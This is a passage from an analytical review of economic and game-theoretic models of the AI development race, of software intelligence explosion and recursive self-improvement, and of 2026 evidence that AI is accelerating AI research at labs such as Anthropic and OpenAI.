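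Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people less careful. The harm also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model hurts everyone. The games were short and played for small sums, and 44% of the analysed participants came from South Africa, so the results are weak evidence of how managers and governments would behave in a race lasting years.

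Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and it played Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. The models may not always have understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round would change the race only 22% of the time.

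## When rival developers would stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

In the 2013 safety-for-speed model, rival developers cannot all stop, because some team always builds the AI. Several more recent models let developers stop, wait or slow down.

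### How far two rivals would go

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same fixed speed. Each can stop at any time but can never restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever, and the risk depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears, and they keep earning from what they have already built.

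A firm whose rival has stopped should stop too when

proportional gain in profit from going further ≤ hazard

where the hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes. Suppose another month of progress would permanently raise a firm's profit by 3% and carries a 2% chance of disaster. The firm gains 3% of its future profits and can expect to lose 2% of them, so it continues. It stops when the risk reaches 3% a month. Its patience makes no difference, because the gain and the loss are both fractions of the same future profits.

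With two active firms, the frontier ends up between two limits. The upper limit is the point where a firm would stop if it always believed its rival was about to stop. Such a firm keeps expecting to win customers by pulling ahead, but its rival keeps pace. If one firm stops at this point, the other has no reason to continue. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping, and neither goes further.

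The lower limit is the point where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never left the starting point, would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from further progress, so the last firm still advancing has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist.

In one example, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by a prize that grows by 30% a year with the firm's own technology. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. (All growth rates here are continuous.) The parameter γ sets how strongly market share depends on being ahead. When the firms are level, a small step forward raises a firm's share at a proportional rate of γ/2. If γ is 1, the total gain from going further is therefore 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 a year. The hazard reaches 0.8 a year after about three and a half years, which is the upper limit on when the firms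 would stop.

| γ | Market share of a firm one year ahead | Lower limit | Chance of disaster by then | Upper limit | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 years | 22% | 1.0 years | 22% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.9 years | 44% | 3.5 years | 78% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.6 years | 36% | 4.7 years | 94% |

When γ is 1, each firm hopes to gain 0.8, of which 0.5 would come from taking the other's customers. When both advance, neither gets that 0.5. If the firms could commit to a common stopping date, they would count only the remaining 0.3 and stop after one year. Competition can therefore raise the chance of disaster from 22% to 78% in this example, even though both firms are fully informed and neither wants a disaster.

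The result depends heavily on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a risk that remains after both firms have stopped, as it might if dangerous systems stayed in use. A firm then faces the present hazard whether or not it stops, so it considers only how much hazard going further would add. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the firms in the example with γ = 1 would never stop. Higher background risk prolongs the race, because firms have less of a future to protect.

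If firms can restart after stopping, the upper limit no longer holds, because the threat of restarting can sustain a longer race. The same threat can also lead both firms to stop earlier than they otherwise would.

### Slow news and little trust

In the model so far, each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If a rival learns of the stop only after a delay, it keeps advancing in the meantime, so the firm that stopped first falls behind and remains exposed to disaster.

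Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a very dangerous technology. The hazard rate is 1 per year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year of racing. A firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25%, and the discount rate is 10%. If both firms stop now, each can expect the equivalent of 10 years of its current profit. If both race forever, each can expect 1.18 years' worth. If one firm stops but its rival never notices and keeps racing, the firm that stopped can expect 0.74 years' worth.

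In this example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. If the average delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop, though each would prefer the other to stop first. When the delay is short enough, they overshoot the upper limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop. Rational firms can still avoid the race in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope the other follows, or both can stop on a date they expect each other to choose. With an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

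- Below about 9%, both firms race until disaster strikes.
- Between about 9% and 17%, rational firms may both stop at once, but it is also an equilibrium for neither ever to stop.
- Above about 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile. At 50%, two rational firms race forever at most about 4% of the time.

These percentages are low because racing in this example almost certainly ends in ruin, so even a small chance of avoiding it is worth taking. With a less dangerous technology, firms would generally need more trust before stopping.

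Faster detection can make it harder for firms to stop together. A firm that is supposed to stop on a certain date may prefer to keep racing until it sees that its rival has stopped. This is dangerous if the news takes years to arrive. Waiting carries little risk when the news arrives quickly, but if both firms wait for each other, neither stops.

If each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, the two can stop together when the average monitoring delay is longer than 2.3 years. When the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below seven months, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will follow soon enough. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, even though a large one would help.

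In a faster takeoff, a rival would advance further during any delay in detecting that another developer had stopped. If AI made research ten times as fast and the rival still needed three months to notice a halt, it would make what used to be two and a half years of progress before it responded.

### A disaster that both sides share

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, the first of two players to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) wins nearly the whole prize, but a disaster hurts both equally. AI becomes safer the longer the players wait, and its value grows at an uncertain rate that they don't control. Neither the growth rate nor the uncertainty affects when they would deploy.

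Suppose deploying costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each player 100, and the loser gets nothing. If the AI is worth V when it works, then

leader's payoff = 0.8 × V − 20 − 10

follower's payoff = −20

The expected loss of 20 from a disaster appears in both payoffs, so it does not affect which is larger. Leading is better than following once V exceeds 12.5, but the leader's payoff is positive only when V exceeds 37.5. Between these values, each player would deploy an AI that it expects to leave it worse off, only because it expects to do even worse if its rival deploys. Tan calls this the suicide region. Making the disaster ten times as harmful deters neither player and widens the region, because the upper end rises from 37.5 to 262.5 while the lower end stays at 12.5.

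This comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. If V is 20, leading gives −14 and following gives −20, but both players would get 0 if neither deployed. Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will accelerate regardless. In *Racing to Ruin*, one firm's decision to stop can lead the other to stop too, which is why a greater hazard shortens that race. The two models therefore differ mainly in how a rival would respond to restraint.

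Tan also shows how concern about safety can speed up deployment. If a player thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%, it will deploy once V reaches 6.25 instead of 12.5. If the harm from a disaster is 200 instead of 100, it will deploy at any value of V to keep the rival from deploying first. Tan cites Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as leaders who have justified taking part in the race on such grounds.

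Sharing the prize would remove the suicide region. With the original numbers, giving the loser 40% makes both players wait until V reaches 62.5, which is also the threshold that maximises their combined payoff. A liability of 200 on the leader, twice each player's loss from a disaster, would have the same effect. But as Tan acknowledges, nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe.

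Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Being first is very valuable, and the risk of disaster rises as firms put less into safety. Each firm chooses its split once and can't respond later to a rival's progress. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

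When the number of firms exceeds a critical number, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. This is close to Tan's reasoning, but here it holds only in a crowded market. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number, and with few firms the extra resources may make AGI safer. One firm can also make the race safer by credibly committing to go slowly, because its rivals then slow down too.

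### Slowing down without stopping

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon said they supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh ask in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government forcing them.

In this model, firms can choose any speed from zero to a fixed maximum, and a firm that pauses can start again. Safety advances steadily at less than the maximum speed, whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen only while the most advanced firm is above the level that safety has reached, but it can then happen even during a pause. As in *Racing to Ruin*, firms earn more as their own technology improves and less as their rival's does, and there is no single final prize.

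For example, suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each one's profit grows by an extra 5% a year. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of 10% a year. With a constant hazard whenever technology is ahead of safety, the result depends on which of these figures the hazard exceeds:

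| Hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | They race |
| 5% to 10% a year | They may race or keep pace with safety |
| Above 10% a year | They can keep pace with safety, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

Between 5% and 10%, both developers would be better off if both slowed down, but neither gains by slowing down if the other never will. Above 10%, a developer gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. Greater danger therefore encourages restraint here, the opposite of Tan's result, because a leader that waits for safety to catch up removes the risk.

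Restraint also requires a leader to give up its lead. In the cooperative equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up while the leader slows down, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. If safety is already too far behind, the leader keeps racing.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If firms see each other's models only after deployment, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With the same discount rate of 30% a year and hazard of 9%, the firms can cooperate if models stay hidden for up to about six years. With a hazard of 6%, the limit falls to less than eleven months, about as long as OpenAI kept the work behind o1 secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay.

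If AI doubled the top speed of capability research and did nothing for safety research, the two limits in the table would rise from 5% and 10% to 15% and 30%. A hazard of 12%, which was enough to rule out constant racing before, would then be too low to sustain cooperation. The hazard would probably rise as well, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

In Gan's 18-month race between three laboratories, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. At that pace, another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. A laboratory that discounts the future by 0.25% a month and counts only a third of the danger it creates would accept the delay for any reduction above 0.0075, so competition for commercial leadership must explain the rest of its unwillingness to wait. Gan chose the strength of this competition to reproduce the 18-month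 pace, so the model shows how strong it would need to be without measuring its actual strength.

In Gan's main scenario, the chance of disaster is 75% if laboratories race and 4% if they share a common limit on research. If only one laboratory holds back, the risk falls much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. If all the laboratories published their findings immediately, they would choose the slower pace without a limit, because none could get ahead. Sharing has the opposite effect in Burtsev's model, because developers there can't change their effort, so sharing only gives them the benefit of each other's ideas.

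On 29 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought China could still catch up with the United States, so democracies that held back might end up permanently under the power of an authoritarian state.

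He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". Governments would accept strict limits only if they understood how powerful AI could become, but then they would also understand how much they could gain by breaking the treaty. If AI can improve itself within months, a country that breaks the treaty could have an overwhelming advantage before others respond. *Racing to Ruin* describes the same problem of delayed detection, but here the prize is so large that even a short delay may be enough.

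Aschenbrenner also thought that a large lead could make AI safer. A country two years ahead can spend six months on safety and still be in front, which isn't possible with a two-month lead. On this view, racing early makes it possible to be careful later, when the systems are most dangerous. But this works only if the leader keeps its lead and is willing to use some of it for safety work. Rivals can also respond by racing harder, which would leave less time for everyone.

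### Is it in anyone's interest to race?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

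Whether two countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma can depend on the size of the risk. Suppose a country gets 100 if it alone builds superintelligence, 0 if only its rival does, 50 if both race and 60 if both hold back. If either country races, there is also some chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If its rival races, a country always does better by racing too. If its rival holds back, it does better by racing only if the chance of disaster is below 40%. The countries therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when the chance is below 40% and a trust dilemma when it is higher. At a 60% chance of disaster, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

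In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan describes, mutual restraint similarly becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. People who disagree about that chance may therefore be describing different games.

Katzke and Futerman accept the two main premises of the case for racing, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to protect themselves, and argue that racing is dangerous if both are true. A state that expects a rival to gain such an advantage has good reason to attack the rival's data centres first. It might hold back if it didn't understand the stakes, but the premises rule that out. It might also hold back if it didn't know about the project, but a project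 this large would be hard to hide. If it held back because it thought it could still win the race, the rival's own victory would be uncertain.

They also point out that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it arrived very suddenly, since other states could keep up with gradual progress. Developers would also be most likely to lose control of it during a sudden jump. Even a state that won the race and kept control might lose its democracy, because the superintelligence would give a few people enormous power at home.

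These arguments give developers less reason to want to win, but they don't fully resolve Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties. A sudden jump makes racing more dangerous, but it also makes it easier to break an agreement before anyone can respond. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could enforce an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This is doubtful now that companies develop their most advanced models alongside commercial products and use the same chips for both.

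In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in anyone's self-interest. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits that racing promises at much lower risk. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so two states could each believe it was the stronger and go to war. They also say that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American race might create the rival it was meant to beat.

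How much the winner would get is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect spying to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, there is less reason to race and less reason to attack a country that does.

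Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what developers are doing from what would benefit them. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities do this doesn't show that it is a good idea. Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others, and dismiss coordination by saying that rivals will never stop.

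Her argument is strongest if each new project adds to the danger. Suppose each horse has an independent 30% chance of containing soldiers who would destroy every city. If only the rival brings one in, there is a 70% chance that both cities survive. If both do, the chance falls to 49%. A selfish city should bring in a horse only if it values surviving with its own horse more than about 1.43 times as much as surviving without one. Tan's model doesn't include this extra danger, because only one AI is ever deployed. Aschenbrenner would probably accept the extra danger, since he thinks life under a rival's superintelligence would be far worse than life with one's own.

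## Models in which AI does the AI research

Most game-theoretic models take the speed of research as given. Other researchers have tried to calculate it by estimating how much work past improvements in AI took and then assuming that AI does that work. Their models can produce a takeoff speed, but nearly all include only one developer.

### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's first takeoff model, from 2023, tracks the effective compute of the world's largest training run, which rises when developers spend more, chips get cheaper or algorithms improve. Takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive work and ends when it could do all of it.

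Davidson's best guess was that AI at the end of takeoff would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI at the start. That increase would take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, or two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. He expected growth to be faster than fivefold and thought a hundredfold was possible, because investors would spend more as AI became profitable and AI would do more of the research. He guessed that AI might already have made AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast by the start of takeoff. In his simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

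Tom Davidson estimated a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, a 50% chance that it would last less than three years and an 80% chance that it would last less than ten. These estimates depend heavily on how hard human-level AI is to build. When he assumed it needs 100,000 times less training compute, the chance of a takeoff within a year rose to 40%.

The model has no separate developers, so it could represent competition only through spending. In its fastest takeoffs, the largest training run grows quickly because it uses a bigger share of the world's existing chips. One developer could do this by outbidding everyone else, but several couldn't all do it at once.

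### Software that improves itself

New chip factories take years to build, but better software can run on existing chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson therefore ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. They call runaway progress from better software alone a "software intelligence explosion".

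Whether this happens in their model depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If software efficiency doubles every six months and research effort every nine, r is 9/6, or 1.5. If research effort instead doubles every four and a half months, r is 0.75.

Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the AI labour the same chips can supply. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, so the doubled labour finishes it in the same time. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the work less than doubles, and slows if r is below 1, because the work more than doubles.

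Eth and Davidson estimated that language models had been doubling in efficiency about every six months. This was a compromise between doubling times of roughly eight months for training efficiency and four months for running efficiency. The first figure excludes improvements made after the main stage of training, and the second includes some savings from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1.

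Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated how fast such an explosion would be in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, but they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, because researchers working in parallel hinder one another and have no extra chips for experiments.

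After this initial jump, the time software takes to double changes as follows:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling the labour multiplies the pace of research by 2^p. If p is 0.3, then 900 times the labour makes research 7.7 times as fast, which is close to their median.

The table uses a p of 0.3. As in the paper, software doubles every three months before automation. An eightfold jump then cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. Twenty-four doublings would have taken six years before automation. This equals three years of overall AI progress in the model, where half of recent progress comes from software and half from computing power.

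| Returns, r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 8 doublings | Time for 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% shorter | 2.4 months | 4.5 months |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 9 months |
| 0.75 | 7% longer | 3.9 months | 22 months |

Progress can be very fast even when r is below 1. When r is 0.75, software progress takes about three years to slow to its old pace, and by then software has doubled 30 times. So for the first year or so, the initial jump in pace matters at least as much as whether r is above 1.

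When r is 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than six months. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by reducing r a little after each doubling, until it reaches zero at some limit on how good software can get. If the limit is 36 doublings away, progress stops accelerating after 12, and the first 24 doublings take 6.8 months instead of 4.5.

They ran the model many times with r between 0.4 and 3.6 (median 1.2) and the limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten away. They estimated about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would be compressed into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten would. A thirtyfold speed-up over a year seemed unattainable to them without a radically new kind of AI. The distance to the limit is mostly guesswork, and they have little confidence in the exact numbers.

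In the model, the explosion takes place inside one developer that never pauses to check its systems or let people catch up. Competition could make this assumption more realistic, because a developer with a close rival has less time to pause. It could also leave each developer with fewer chips for experiments than a single project would have. If rivals shared their results, each would have more ideas to work with, but the model can't be used to calculate how much this would help.

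### Multiplying the links in a loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the feedback into links and describe each by its elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength.

The basic model has two loops. In the first, today's algorithms directly affect how quickly researchers find better ones. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates without additional people or chips if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

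For example, suppose 1% better algorithms directly raise the yearly amount of new progress by 0.2%. They also raise AI capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability raises new progress by 1.2%. This second loop has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6, which brings the total to 0.8 with the direct effect included. Percentage growth then slows unless the developer adds people or chips. If AI became more useful in research, so that 1% more capability raised new progress by 1.8%, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

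The second loop needs AI to get better only at finding algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability, unlike the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate first, because a computer can check quickly whether a program runs faster but not whether a business plan is good. A developer might then pull far ahead on research benchmarks without a similar lead in economic or military power. But narrow progress could also improve broad capabilities, for instance if AI found a way to learn new tasks from much less data.

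Acceleration can also be temporary, ending when a process that AI cannot improve becomes the bottleneck. If training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98, and no further improvement to that process can raise it past 2.

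To estimate whether the loops are strong enough today, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. A threefold gain in efficiency is worth about seven points on the index. To sustain this growth without more people or chips, those seven points alone would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise it by roughly 15%.

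By one estimate, the actual gain has been no more than about 9% per point. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes their work four times as fast. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, and the true speedup is probably lower. If it is twofold, the gain is only about 4% per point.

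The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. The same paper cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3, 3.5 or 10 a year. If the highest estimate is used and everything else is unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and a fourfold uplift would be enough to cross it. But research inputs have probably been growing more than threefold a year recently, which would raise the threshold.

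So the loops were probably not self-sustaining in September 2026, but they may not have been far from it. Cunningham and colleagues think the loops are getting stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on deciding what to do next in a project, its 2025 models did better half the time, and by April 2026 its best model did better 64% of the time.

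A larger version of the model adds a financial loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue and the developer spends it on chips and data. Competition would matter most in this loop. Price cuts by rivals would weaken it for each developer, even if total spending on AI kept rising. However, developers still get most of their money from investors, whose willingness to fund them may depend on who they think is winning.

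### Whether chips would hold research back

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion mostly argue that AI researchers would run out of chips for experiments. The researchers may be able to reason about which training method should work, but they would still have to test it. If experiments take up half the time in a research project and the chips can't run them faster, infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's pace.

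Davidson and Houlden use a formula without this limit. With a p of 0.3, every tenfold increase in AI labour doubles the pace of research, however few chips are left for each researcher. This assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce computing power, an assumption they call important. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well labour can replace computing power for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

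Historical data can't easily show how much extra researchers could do with a fixed number of chips, because developers were adding researchers and chips at the same time. Crediting all the gains to the researchers would give too high an estimate. Davidson and Houlden lower their estimate of r to allow for this, but the size of the correction is a matter of judgement.

Proponents of these models base their claim that computing power matters less than sceptics think mainly on researchers' estimates. In interviews for the AI 2027 scenario, researchers guessed that they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. Five researchers in another survey expected fully automated research to make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. These are guesses about conditions that none of the researchers has experienced.

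Davidson and Eth also point out that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a small test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. AI systems doing the research could also choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and make fewer coding mistakes. But these improvements help only if small tests remain a good guide to large models.

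Hans Gundlach and others estimated that algorithms had been improving by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Some discoveries may therefore help little until a developer has enough computing power to use them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this, in which better algorithms eventually stop helping at all unless training runs also grow.

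Cunningham and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the same data. Developers have expected more chips every year, so they have had little reason to look for algorithms that work best with a fixed number. Automated researchers with no prospect of more chips might look for those algorithms, though nobody knows how many exist.

Sceptics also expect the easy discoveries to run out. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect at least several successive tenfold improvements. Others think that most apparent progress in algorithms has come from better training data, and that some of those improvements can't be repeated. AI might be able to produce more of that data itself, particularly for tasks whose answers a computer can check.

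If chips are the bottleneck, competition affects takeoff speed mainly through its effect on which developers have them, and a merger that pooled their chips would speed up takeoff a lot. If labour can replace chips fairly easily, splitting the chips among rivals slows takeoff much less.

### The time it takes to train a successor

Training each successor also takes time, as Ord points out in his objection to smooth growth curves. Eth and Davidson think developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, a developer can train an equally good model in half the time, but it gives up the better model it could have trained in the original time.

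Burtsev calculates how this delay limits growth. If each improvement leads to one that is 1.5 times as large in the next generation, and each generation takes six months, the effect can grow by at most 50% every six months. More research can't raise this limit unless it shortens the cycle. In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 53 years with weak feedback that never sustains itself, and less than six months with the strongest feedback.

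In August 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its AI Futures Model to simulate the leading developer's training run, so discoveries no longer improve that developer's AI straight away. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

The first milestone in this model is AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The forecasters estimate when this will happen partly from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the extra speed, or uplift minus 1, doubled every five months. In a simplified version, AI reaches the milestone when uplift is 20, so the extra speed has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months.

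The answer depends a lot on the starting uplift. The same calculation gives 13 months if uplift is 4, as Anthropic's employees reported, and 3.7 years if it is 1.04, close to the lowest value Kokotajlo considered plausible.

The speed of takeoff after this milestone depends on how much computing power the developer has and how good its AI is at choosing experiments, a skill the forecasters call research taste. They don't model AI speeding up chip design or production, which could shorten the slower takeoffs considerably.

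The model represents the leading company but no rivals that respond to it. Its forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so competition can't make them try harder, though it could change how many chips they get. If the leader would slow down without a close rival, the forecasts already include the effect of competition.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

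Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, by this estimate it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. But the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models.

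This is good evidence that AI is making research faster, but it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. In a self-sustaining loop, the pace would keep rising even if Anthropic stopped adding people and chips. A single large jump in productivity could also double the pace. In the example with an r of 0.75, research becomes much faster when AI takes over and then gradually slows down. Burtsev adds that a loop may become self-amplifying before anyone can tell it apart from ordinary acceleration.

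*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and suggests that the data fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. The jump might come from building a larger kind of model, in which case it wouldn't repeat every year. The faster progress afterwards is more relevant to self-improvement.

METR's finding also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers. The research group Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, at about the time developers began training models to reason at length. The fourth measure, which used unusual programming problems and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This is consistent with narrow capabilities accelerating first. The timing also suggests a cause other than automated research, since people had developed the new training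 methods.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Competition thus makes it harder for outsiders to tell how strong the feedback is.

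Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei called for pacing the frontier while METR was still doing this work. Anthropic's faster progress is consistent with the company feeling unable to slow down alone, but better tools would have sped up its progress even if it had no rivals.

Direct reports of how much work AI does show a steeper rise. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that in August AI did 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The paper's many contributors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

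The speed-up from AI depends on more than the share of the work it does. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would be 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74% and can attempt work that nobody had time for. It could be smaller if AI mostly took over easy tasks or if people spent a long time checking the results.

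Employees' own estimates of their productivity have similar problems. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. People also find it hard to judge how much time AI saves them. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't necessarily mean they made eight times as many useful discoveries.

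### A sudden drop in prediction error

In November 2026 Pachocki published a different kind of measurement in *Perplexity and Intelligence*: the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, teaches it to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

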